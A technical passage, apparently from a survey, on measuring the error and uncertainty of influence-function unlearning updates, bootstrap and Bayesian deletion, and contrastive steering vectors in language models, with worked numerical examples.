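Some of the error comes from the approximate inverse, and work in 2025 reduced this part. The older iterative method, the Neumann series, repeatedly corrects its estimate by a small multiple α of the remaining error. After J iterations, the estimate in a direction with curvature h is a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)^J of the correct size. With α = 0.1 and 200 iterations, the estimate is complete where h is 1 but only 2% of the correct size where h is 0.001. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping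 early has nearly the same effect as extra damping of 1/(αJ), which is 0.05 here.

A faster alternative called EKFAC treats each layer separately and estimates the curvature from much smaller matrices. Its answer is biased, and more computation does not reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASTRA, iterates the series but uses EKFAC to rescale the directions so that they all converge at similar speeds. It usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the plain series can need thousands.

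ASTRA was tested by retraining on 100 random halves of each training set, with several seeds per half, and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. For the language model GPT-2, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models. The correlation was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging ASTRA's predictions over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional image network, the averaged predictions reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC, though some of the difference may come from the averaging.

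These are clear improvements, but a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the ranks, and it doesn't measure scale. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note that approximations like EKFAC can rank effects well and still get their size wrong by a large factor. They propose a correction that needs no retraining. Multiplying a vector by the Hessian and then by the approximate inverse should return the same vector, so if the result is consistently too long or too short, one number can rescale it. Scale is the first thing to check when using EKFAC for an unlearning update, because a scale error directly changes the length of the step.

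Other methods avoid the full inverse. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes many copies of a model on randomly perturbed losses and measures how the loss on a training example varies together with the loss on a test example across the copies. In theory this covariance has the same form as the influence function, and on CIFAR-10 the method was about as accurate as EKFAC. However, the experiments use the correlation instead of the covariance, and an editor cannot determine from a correlation how far to move the parameters.

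Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, compute influence only in the last layer, where the loss is convex, and use the scores to decide how strongly to unlearn each example. Restricting the calculation to the last layer makes it manageable, but assumes that the earlier layers would stay much the same if the model were retrained without the forget set.

### Retraining gives a different model each time

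Even with an exact inverse Hessian, an influence-function update would not predict one particular retrained model, because the result of retraining depends on the random seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore try to predict how removing data changes the distribution of trained models.

Their experiment on single removals shows why early tests could look so bad. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete, removed one example at a time, and compared the actual outcomes with predictions from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows an example's effect through every training step. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. The predictions were fairly good, but the effect of one example was much smaller than the variation between seeds.

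If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between the average of n runs with the data and the average of n runs without it has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an effect of 0.1σ to be twice its standard error, n must be 800, whereas for an effect of σ, n must be 8. Testing the removal of a group, which usually has a larger effect, therefore takes far fewer runs than testing the removal of a single example.

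Unrolled differentiation also leads to a derivation of influence functions that does not need a convex loss. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the example loses weight. In a single direction with curvature h, learning rate η and gradient g for the example, and ignoring the random choice of batches, each training step changes r to

r_new = (1 − ηh) r + ηg.

This stops changing when r = g/h, which is the influence-function answer. The argument uses only the curvature where training ends, so it still holds if the loss has other minima.

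Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each training step. If training converges to a local minimum, r converges to the influence function, apart from a component in the flat directions. The proof requires the learning rate to decrease suitably and the removed example to have no gradient along the flat directions. In a second derivation, they assume that the trained parameters follow a probability distribution concentrated at the lowest loss. The influence function is then the small parameter shift that comes closest to producing the new distribution.

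These theorems mean that adding the influence-function change to a trained model gives an approximate draw from the distribution of retrained models. They apply only to small changes in the data, so the factor of 1 − s remains a problem for large groups. They also assume long training. The formula for r behaves exactly like the Neumann series, and with η = 0.1 and h = 0.001 it covers only 2% of the distance in 200 steps. A short training run therefore responds weakly in nearly flat directions, and some damping may bring the prediction closer to real retraining than an exact inverse would.

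Removing data can also change how much trained models vary. In the concrete experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random groups of training data by their effect on the average prediction and, separately, on its variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups, about what chance would give. None of the influence-function methods they tried predicted the changes in variance well, so an update that is right on average can still give the wrong variance.

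### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, also start from the variation between runs. They ask how easily someone could tell from a model's loss whether its training data included a given group of examples. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by one point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average effects are equal, but the first is much easier to detect in a single run.

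They describe each group by two error rates. The false alarm rate α is the chance of concluding that the group was absent when it was present, and the miss rate β is the chance of the opposite mistake. Using a result from the theory of privacy, they show that after many similar training steps the relation between the two rates approaches a simple form with one parameter:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

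where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the losses are normal with equal spread, the size of μ is the shift in the average divided by the standard deviation between runs. With μ = 1, a test with 5% false alarms detects the removal 26% of the time. With μ = 3 it does so 91% of the time.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm instead collects signals at many points within one run. At each point, it compares the gradient on the test example with the average gradient on two batches, one that includes the group and one that does not. It subtracts the matching signals of an auxiliary model to make successive measurements less dependent on each other. Finally, it tries every threshold for separating the two sets of signals and keeps the largest μ in either direction.

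That last step pushes the score away from zero even if the group has no effect. The signals also come from different stages of one run, so they may not vary as separate runs do.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on instructions, some of them deliberately biased. They compared f-INE with LESS, which averages gradient similarities over training. For each example, they divided the standard deviation of its scores across three seeds by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE.

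A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is very imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. If two methods had the same true spread, the ratio of their observed standard deviations would fall between 0.16 and 6.2 in 95% of cases, and a 64% reduction is a ratio of 0.36, which is within that range. Averaging over many examples helps less than it seems to, because all of them share the same three runs. The measure may also favour f-INE, since dividing by the average inflates the measure for scores near zero, and f-INE's choice of threshold keeps its scores away from zero.

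The paper's main tests check whether f-INE finds bad examples. They do not compare its scores with the results of retraining, so the scores could be stable but inaccurate. In one test, the top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS. This supports using f-INE to search for suspicious data, but not using its scores to set the size of an unlearning update.

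### Measuring the error of an update

An editor can estimate the error of an influence-function update by retraining the network without the removed data in a few cases and comparing the results with the update's predictions. The comparison should use outputs such as test losses or the probabilities of particular answers, not individual weights.

The test groups should resemble the expected requests in size and in how similar their examples are. If one hospital is likely to withdraw its records, testing on random groups of patients would make the update look more accurate than it is. Retraining should start from scratch and use the original number of steps. If that takes too much compute and the editor continues training from the existing model instead, a control run should continue for just as long on all the data.

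Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 1,050 models, with 50 seeds for each of 20 random removals and 50 for the full data. A smaller study with five removal groups and ten seeds would need 60 runs, including ten on the full data. For a fine-tuned language model, only the fine-tuning has to be repeated if the forget set was not in the earlier training data.

Suppose that the models trained on the full data have an average test loss of 0.50. Applying the update for one group to each of them raises the average to 0.55, and retraining without the group raises it to 0.58. The update has made 0.05 of a required change of 0.08, so its error is −0.03. If the losses of both the edited and the retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, and the two sets use different seeds, the uncertainty depends on the number of seeds as follows:

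| Seeds in each set | Standard error | 95% interval for the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.024 | −0.098 to 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.013 | −0.058 to −0.002 |
| 50 | 0.006 | −0.042 to −0.018 |

With three seeds, the editor could not tell whether the update falls short. Ten seeds give some evidence that it does, and fifty give strong evidence.

These intervals apply to one group, but the next request will involve a different one. If the errors for five test groups are roughly normal and the next group is of the same kind, a 95% interval for its error extends about three standard deviations of the five errors to either side of their average. The interval is so wide because there are only five groups. The editor should also report the ratio of predicted to actual change, here 0.05/0.08 = 0.63, because a rank correlation would not show the shortfall.

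A report of the error should also give the standard deviation between retrained models. In this example both are 0.03, so the update's bias is detectable with enough runs, but the loss of a single edited model would not look unusual among those of retrained models.

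## Estimating the spread by bootstrap and repeated training

Retraining with new seeds leaves out the uncertainty that comes from sampling the data. The bootstrap includes it by fitting the model many times to resampled versions of the data. It needs no formula for the error of an edit, which makes it attractive for neural networks, but every repetition requires a training run.

### Bootstrapping the whole pipeline

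Suppose an editor wants the uncertainty of some output of the edited model, such as its error rate or its probability for one answer. The bootstrap repeats four steps B times:

1. Give each training example a random weight. In the ordinary bootstrap, this is the number of times the example comes up in N draws with replacement from the N examples.
2. Train a model from a new seed on the weighted data.
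3. Apply the edit by the same rule as before.
4. Record the output.

The standard deviation of the B recorded values estimates the standard error. The sample stands in for the population, so drawing from it imitates collecting new data. For the hundred measurements, the editor would resample all hundred and remove every copy of the ten withdrawn. The resulting averages have a standard deviation of about 0.158, which agrees with the formula.

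The third step repeats the editing rule, so the weight change differs from run to run. For example, a knowledge edit requires computing a new key and value for each trained model. If the editor chose settings such as the learning rate based on results on the original model, each repetition should redo that choice.

An ordinary bootstrap resample has a 37% chance of omitting any given example, so if the forget set is a single record, there is nothing to unlearn in more than a third of the runs. One solution is to resample only the retained data, which treats the unlearning request as fixed. Another is to keep every example and use Dirichlet weights, which are random positive numbers scaled to average 1. These weights and the counts from ordinary resampling both have a variance close to 1, and they give the same standard error in large samples.

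If the outputs are roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 24% with 10 runs, 14% with 25 and 5% with 200.

A bootstrap measures spread but not bias. The update in the earlier example, which made 63% of the required change, could have a narrow bootstrap interval around the wrong value. The editor can detect this bias by also training a model without the forget set on each resample and recording the difference between its output and the updated model's.

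### Repeating only the edit

Most evaluations of unlearning take a shortcut. They start from one trained model and repeat only the edit, with a different seed each time. Lanyon and colleagues explain why this cannot replace new training runs. Let σ_T² be the variance of a score between trained models, after averaging over edits, and σ_E² the variance between edits of the same model. With I trained models and J edits of each, the average score has variance

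(σ_T² + σ_E²/J) / I.

A larger J reduces only the second term. UNSIR, one of the methods tested, trains the model on artificial noise to damage its ability to recognize a class. For UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class, σ_T² averaged 38.6 and σ_E² averaged 22.9, in squared percentage points. Someone who edits one trained model ten times would see a standard deviation of 4.8 points and calculate a standard error of 1.5. The true standard error is 6.4, because all ten runs share the same trained model. Editing ten trained models once each would reduce it to 2.5.

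Training usually costs much more than editing, so a few edits per trained model can still be worthwhile. The best number is

J = √(σ_E² c_T / (σ_T² c_E)), rounded up,

where c_T is the cost of a training run and c_E the cost of one edit and its evaluation. For UNSIR, it was about three. A 95% interval of one point either side of the average would then require about 180 trained models, but an interval of five points either side would need only eight. These intervals are for the average over many trained models. The score of a single edited model has a standard deviation of 7.8 points, which more runs do not reduce.

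| What the editor repeats | Randomness included | Randomness missed |
|---|---|---|
| The edit, from one trained model | Edit | Data sample; training seed |
| Training on the same data from new seeds, then the edit | Training seed; edit | Data sample |
| Resampling, training from new seeds, then the edit | Data sample; training seed; edit | Anything held fixed, such as a pretrained starting model |

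If every run uses the same test questions, all three versions also miss the variation between questions.

With a deterministic edit such as SSD, the shortcut shows no spread, and some knowledge editors also return identical results at every seed. The original SSD code gave different results between repetitions only because it mistakenly averaged the gradients in each batch before squaring them. This made the result depend on how the examples were shuffled into batches. Lanyon and colleagues corrected the mistake, and the variation between edits disappeared.

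They also fine-tuned five copies of the language model Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, then unlearned part of the data from each. With gradient ascent, the five results covered nearly the full range of possible scores. Each fine-tuning run took about ten minutes, so repeating it is practical. But all five copies started from the same pretrained model, so their spread doesn't include variation from pretraining.

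The spread also depends on the length of the edit. Yu and colleagues repeated their unlearning of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The 95% intervals for the log-probability of the targeted responses were narrow for the first few steps and then widened steadily. A spread measured after a short edit therefore probably underestimates the spread after a longer one.

### How much comes from the data and how much from the seed

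Jain and Bates measured the two contributions in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (October 2025). Their measure is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1 and largest when all answers are equally likely. If two models both give an answer a probability of 70%, the measure is zero. If one gives it 90% and the other 50%, the average is still 70% but the measure is 0.10.

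When two-class models disagree only slightly, this quantity is close to the variance of the probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. Bayesian statisticians call it the mutual information between the parameters and the answer. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap and Bayesian versions agree as the data grow. Their proof assumes that the model is correctly specified and that the data determine its parameters, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

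To separate the contributions, they created 25 reweighted versions of each dataset and trained 25 models from different seeds on each version. The seed component is the disagreement among the 25 models that share a version, averaged over the versions. The data-resampling component is the disagreement among the versions' average predictions. The two components add up to the total.

They also trained a deep ensemble, which is a group of networks with the same architecture and data but different seeds. Each task took 650 models, with 25 seeds for each of 25 resamples and another 25 models in the ensemble. A CIFAR-10 model trained in about half an hour, so training all 650 one after another would take about two weeks. For ImageNet, they cut the resamples, seeds and ensemble size to ten each, for a total of 110 models.

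| Task | Training data | Method | Data component / seed component | Ensemble / seed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 photographs in 10 classes | Image network trained from scratch | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes | Image network trained from scratch | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC | 900 images of benign or malignant skin lesions | Small network on features from a pretrained one | 0.66 | 0.84 |
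| AG News | 120,000 news articles on 4 topics | Fine-tuned small language model | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Each ratio is the slope of a line fitted across the test examples. The seed component was larger in all four tasks, and the ensemble approximated it with 25 models instead of 625. If the components behave like variances, an interval based on seeds alone is about 5% too narrow for CIFAR-10 and 22% too narrow for ISIC. A nominal 95% interval would then have about 94% coverage for CIFAR-10 and 87% for ISIC.

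The true ratios may be slightly lower than the published ones, because an average over 25 seeds still contains some seed noise. If that noise is independent across versions of the data, it adds about 1/25, or 0.04, to the ratio. For ImageNet, with groups of ten, it adds about 0.1.

The choice of weights has a larger effect. Replacing the Dirichlet weights used in the main experiments with ordinary resampling raised the ratio to 0.24 for CIFAR-10 and 0.47 for AG News, but lowered it slightly for ISIC, to 0.61. The Dirichlet figure for CIFAR-10, 0.11, could be too low because a network that can fit every example may hardly respond to how the examples are weighted, while 0.24 could be too high because ordinary resampling leaves out more than a third of the distinct images. With Dirichlet weights and only 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was 0.21, so the seed component was still much the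 larger of the two on a small dataset.

Jain and Bates report no error bars for these ratios. By their count, repeating everything five times would mean training 13,000 models. They also did not edit any of the models. An edit such as SSD can turn small differences between trained models into large ones, so their ratios are only a rough guide to the spread after editing.

An editor who wants only the total spread can train 25 models instead of 650, each on a new resample with a new seed, since their spread includes both sources of variation. A small data component is harder to measure separately. With 25 runs, an estimated variance has a relative error of about 29%, so subtracting one such estimate from another would not reliably reveal a component of 11%. Averaging over many test examples helps, but only partly, because the examples share the same runs.

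The seed component is also easier to reduce. Averaging the predictions of 25 models divides it by 25 and leaves the data component unchanged. In all four tasks, the data component would then be larger. Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would, but this is true only until the ensemble has averaged out most of the seed noise.

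### Cheaper routes

Influence functions can also approximate a bootstrap without any further training. For each set of random example weights, one multiplies every example's influence by its change in weight and adds the results to the trained parameters to get a new set of parameters.

Jain and Bates tried it on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on 6,000 images of handwritten digits. They calculated influence for the last two layers only and produced 100 approximate models. For comparison, they also estimated uncertainty with dropout, switching off random units during prediction and measuring how much repeated predictions disagreed. The two sets of estimates were correlated, but those from influence functions were about ten times smaller.

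Their explanation is that the approximation misses the variation between training runs because it starts from a single trained network. That would fit the CIFAR-10 result, where the data component was about a tenth of the total. But it is a hypothesis, and the comparison involves only one small network. Holding the earlier layers fixed could also make the estimates too small, and dropout is itself an approximation. Training 25 copies of LeNet-5 from different seeds would show whether variation between runs accounts for the missing uncertainty.

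The infinitesimal jackknife needs no resampling at all. The ordinary jackknife leaves out each example in turn and combines the resulting changes into a variance. The infinitesimal version replaces each refit with an influence function, and for an output f it gives

Var(f) ≈ Σ (∇fᵀH⁻¹g_i)²,

where ∇f is the vector of slopes of f with respect to the parameters. This is the sandwich variance carried over from the parameters to an output. It assumes that training has reached a minimum with an invertible Hessian, and that retraining would end near the same minimum. An edited network often fails the first condition, because the edit can leave it some distance from the minimum of the retained loss.

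Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, use this kind of covariance to imitate an ensemble. They place a normal distribution around one trained network and approximate the average prediction of all the networks in it. With two classes, if the log-odds have mean μ and variance s², the average probability is close to the one for log-odds of

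μ / √(1 + πs²/8).

With μ = 2 and s = 2, the probability falls from 88% to 78%. Lu and colleagues point out that the theory behind the covariance does not fully apply to networks, because different parameters can give the same function. They scale the covariance by a factor tuned on held-out data. This can improve the predictions, but the tuned spread no longer estimates a standard error.

*Discriminative Jackknife* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) was an early attempt to replace leave-one-out training in deep networks, with the aim of giving intervals for new outcomes. For each training example i, the method uses first- and second-order influence functions to approximate the model trained without it. It then computes that model's absolute error r_i on the omitted example and its prediction f_i(x) for the new case. The interval runs from a low quantile of f_i(x) − r_i to a high quantile of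 f_i(x) + r_i, so it is wider where the prediction depends heavily on single training examples. The method assumes a positive definite Hessian and a loss that is convex near the trained parameters. Alaa and van der Schaar name its main limitation as the amount of computation, which grows with the number of examples and parameters.

Other methods keep the full pipeline but run it fewer times. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (Liu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with Lam's cheap bootstrap (2022), which can work with a single resample. The cheap bootstrap measures how far each resampled result is from the original and uses a wider Student-t interval to allow for the small number of runs. With one resample, the multiplier is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval is usually too wide to be useful. The multiplier falls to 2.57 with five resamples and 2.23 with ten.

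The bootstrap assumes that the resampled results vary around the original result as the original varies around the truth. In a network, the original run has its own seed noise, which affects every distance measured from its result. The interval therefore tends to be too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

The orthogonal bootstrap splits each resampled result into a part that is linear in the resampling weights and a remainder. The infinitesimal jackknife gives the variance of the linear part exactly, so only the remainder and its covariance with the linear part need simulation. With n examples, the linear part is of order 1/√n and the remainder is of order 1/n, so the number of refits needed can stay constant instead of growing in proportion to n.

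Liu and colleagues prove this for outputs that change smoothly with the data distribution. Least squares meets this condition except in degenerate cases, and the method suits unlearning in least-squares models. When a network is trained from a new seed each time, the seed noise goes into the remainder and does not shrink as n grows. If the data account for only a tenth of the variance, as they did for CIFAR-10, calculating the linear part exactly removes at most a tenth of the variance the simulation has to estimate.

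Resampling takes much less compute for a steering vector or a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task), because the model stays the same.

### Dividing the forget set out of a posterior

A Bayesian model replaces the single best parameter vector with a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each parameter value. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, reverse the multiplication:

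p(θ | retained data) ∝ p(θ | all data) / p(forget set | θ).

This holds if the two data sets are independent given θ. The result is the posterior that retraining would give, so its spread is the correct uncertainty after deletion if the model and the original posterior are correct.

The hundred measurements show how the spread changes. Suppose that the noise has a known standard deviation of 1.5 and that the prior is flat. The precision of a normal distribution is one divided by its variance, and each measurement contributes 1/2.25 = 0.444. The original posterior has a mean of 5.0 and a precision of 44.4. The likelihood of the ten withdrawn measurements has its peak at 8.0 and a precision of 4.4. Dividing normal curves subtracts their precisions, which leaves 40.0, and the new mean is

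(44.4 × 5.0 − 4.4 × 8.0) / 40.0 = 4.67.

The variance grows from 0.0225 to 0.0250, and the standard deviation from 0.150 to 0.158. A deletion of this kind always increases the variance when the noise level is known. If the model also estimates the noise, removing outliers can reduce the variance, just as it reduced the standard error in the earlier calculation.

Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, derive the same rule from the requirement that deletion neither lose nor add information. The result of the division must have a finite total, or it cannot be normalized to a probability distribution. They also extend the rule to models that use a loss in place of a likelihood. Deletion then multiplies the posterior by exp(wℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the forget set and w is the weight the loss had during learning. Removing two sets one after the other gives the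 same result as removing them together.

All of this requires the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a deep network. Nguyen and colleagues note that variational inference, a common method that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, often understates the variance. In the example, an approximate posterior might have the right mean of 5.0 but twice the correct precision, 88.9. Dividing out the same ten measurements then gives a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 0.109. The mean moves less than half as far as it should, and the interval around it is too narrow. An overconfident posterior therefore leads to both incomplete forgetting and understated uncertainty.

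If a posterior is too wide, subtracting the forget set's contribution can leave an invalid, negative precision. This happens, for example, when the precision in some direction is 4.0 and the forget set contributes 4.4. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the curvature at the trained parameters. The update subtracts the curvature of the forgotten data from the precision matrix, and the result can be invalid because the approximation uses the curvature at only one point.

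The test used a network with 50 hidden units and 300 noisy points from a sine wave. Deleting the middle 200 points left two clusters of 50. A retrained model should be very uncertain in the gap. The Laplace update represented the uncertainty better than the variational one but moved the predictions less. Both were very sensitive to a setting that controls the strength of forgetting. In one variational result, the predictions missed a cluster of retained points.

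To reduce such failures, Nguyen and colleagues ignore the forget set's likelihood wherever the approximate posterior falls below a chosen fraction of its peak, since the approximation is least reliable there. A fraction of 1 means no unlearning, so the choice of fraction also affects how much the model forgets. A posterior around one trained network also does not cover the other minima that new seeds might reach.

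### Which spread to use

To judge whether an edited model is close to a retrained one, the editor should keep the data fixed and vary the seeds. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, also fix the dataset and forget set when they define unlearning, and compare the distribution of unlearned parameters with the distribution that retraining would produce.

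Adding the variation from resampling to this comparison would make it too lenient. Suppose that retrained models have test losses with a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, and that the variance from resampling the data is 0.66 times the variance between seeds, as it was for ISIC. The total standard deviation is then 0.039. An edited model whose loss is 0.07 above the retrained average is 2.3 standard deviations away if only seed variation is counted, which is suspicious, but 1.8 away if resampling is included, which could pass as ordinary.

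A claim about the population must account for variation from both the data and the seed. If the whole procedure were repeated with another sample of patients, the standard deviation of the loss would be 0.039 for a single edited model and 0.025 for the average over 25 seeds. Nearly all of the 0.025 comes from the data, so more seeds would hardly reduce it, and a more precise claim would require more patients.

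## Measuring the uncertainty of steering vectors and patching results

Steering vectors require little computation, but separating two kinds of uncertainty about them is harder. A vector computed from few examples may point in the wrong direction, and even a precisely estimated vector can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

### The error in the direction

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested widely. Each prompt is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, such as taking 10 dollars now instead of 100 dollars next week. The operator runs the model once with each answer appended and records the activations of one layer at the answer. If d_i is the difference between the two recordings for prompt i, the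 steering vector is the average over n prompts:

v̂ = (1/n) Σ d_i.

Suppose the differences vary independently around a true mean μ. Let s, the signal, be the length of μ, and let T, the total variance, be the sum of the variances of d_i over all dimensions. Averaging n pairs leaves an error with an expected squared length of T/n. If this error spreads over many dimensions, hardly any of it lies along μ. The squared length of v̂ is then about s² + T/n, while its component along μ is about s. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is that component divided by the length of v̂, so

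cos² ≈ s² / (s² + T/n).

With a signal of 1 and a total variance of 24, eight pairs give a squared cosine of about 1/(1 + 3), or a cosine of about 0.5. With 240 pairs, the cosine is about 0.95.

The noisy vector is also too long. With eight pairs, its length is about 2 instead of 1, but its component along μ is still about 1. Steering with the raw average therefore adds about the right amount along μ, plus a component of length 1.7 in other directions. Rescaling the vector to length 1 halves the component along μ.

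Sampling error in a steering vector may have little effect on the model's behavior. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random unit vectors, at right angles to the steering vector, to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. On 100 held-out prompts, the effect of steering changed by about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the original therefore need not steer weakly. But sampling error may matter more than these random additions, because it lies mostly along directions in which the activations of real prompts differ, and the model is more likely to respond to those.

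In practice the operator has to estimate the cosine from the pairs. A simple way is to split the pairs in half, compute a vector from each half, and take the cosine r between the two vectors. For the vector from all the pairs, cos² ≈ 2r/(1 + r). In the example with eight pairs, r is about 0.14, which gives the correct cosine of about 0.5.

The bootstrap overestimates the cosine between the estimated vector v̂ and the true mean μ, because the resampled vectors vary around v̂, which already contains an error. With eight pairs, a resampled vector has a cosine of about 0.78 with v̂, but v̂ has a cosine of only 0.5 with μ. With 240 pairs, the discrepancy is negligible.

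To measure how quickly a steering vector's direction stabilises as pairs are added, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors from random subsets with the vector from all 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviour datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Most datasets had a cosine above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate agreement with the true direction, because the 500-pair vector has its own error and includes the subset. Under the formula above, a dataset that just reaches 0.95 with 150 pairs has a total variance of about 24 times the squared signal, and its 150-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction.

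Adding more pairs reduces only random error. If a random tenth of the pairs have their answers swapped, the average vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its length, however many pairs there are. Other faults also rotate the vector. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) mixed in pairs from a different behaviour and found that the vector turned towards that behaviour. In one such test, a robust estimate of the mean restored much of the vector's useful length but left its angle about as wrong as before.

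### Inputs that move the wrong way

Let g_j be the slope of the behaviour score on input j with respect to the activations. For a small push, the effect of steering on that input is

g_j · v̂ = g_j · μ + g_j · (v̂ − μ).

Using more pairs shrinks the last term. If g_j · μ, which depends on the input, is negative, a more precise vector will move that input the wrong way more reliably.

In a 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues measured steering on 40 datasets by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer that shows the target behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The effect varied widely between inputs in every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some of this variation came from the answer format, because steering worked better when the target answer had a particular label, such as "B" or "Yes",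 even though the training pairs used the labels equally often.

Braun later computed vectors from 250 pairs and tested each on 500 other prompts. The logit difference moved the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. An average can hide this. If the effects are normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, 31% of inputs move the wrong way, yet the 95% interval for the mean over 500 prompts runs from 0.82 to 1.18. A shift in the logit difference does not always change the model's answer, so the share of answers that get worse may be smaller.

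Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats shows that the two kinds of uncertainty are separate. When the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and left the answer blank, vectors built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector in most datasets. But no format steered clearly better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. Vectors built from different formats for the same behaviour had cosines with each other of between 0.07 and 0.86. A vector can therefore have very little sampling error and still be only one of several reasonable candidates for the behaviour's direction.

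### Agreement among the pairs as a warning sign

An operator can get some warning of unreliable steering before applying a vector. Braun measured agreement among the 250 differences by computing the cosine between each one and their average. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way in the six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompt format, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

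The number of pairs required also depends on how well the individual differences agree. These differences had similar lengths in all the datasets, but where they disagreed, they cancelled and the average was short. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Squaring this ratio and subtracting 1 gives T/s², which is about 3 for the most steerable datasets and at least 15 for the least steerable. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 therefore takes about 28 pairs for the most steerable datasets and at least 140 for the least steerable.

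Braun steered with the average vectors at their original length, so datasets with low agreement were also steered less strongly. This probably accounts for part of the correlation between agreement and the size of the effect. It does not explain the correlation between agreement and inputs that moved the wrong way, because shortening a vector does not change the sign of a small effect. The correlation with wrong-way inputs is therefore better evidence.

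Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the summed variances of the two sets of activations. This ratio's correlation with the strength of steering ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. The ratio is not quite s²/T, because the two activations from one prompt share much of their variation, and the shared part cancels in the difference. In simulated activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the vector recovered that direction, as expected from the formula for the cosine.

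The length of a steering vector alone is a poor predictor of how well it steers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relation across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and the quality of steering (R² = 0.002). This does not contradict the other two results, because the paper did not divide the difference by its noise, and it scored how strongly the steered model expressed a trait rather than how much steering had changed that expression.

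### Comparing with random vectors

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its behavior, so a steering effect needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model's stories towards and away from social events. At one steering strength, a random direction alone lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2). Compared with the unsteered model, steering towards social events raised the score by 17.1 points and steering away lowered it by 24.4. Compared with the random direction, the effects were +23.7 and −17.8, so the choice of baseline determines which of the two looks stronger. The study used only one random direction, and another could have given a different correction.

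A steering vector's effect should be compared with the spread of effects from individual random vectors, not just their average. A random vector and its negative are equally likely and, for small pushes, have opposite effects, so the average is near zero almost by construction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, drew 20 random vectors for each setting. Even if the steering vector has a larger effect than all 20, the p-value can be no lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 random vectors.

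In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used 320 directions of each of three kinds to test a vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B. Because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, they adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated text by about the same amount. The steering vector itself raised the average score by 4.23.

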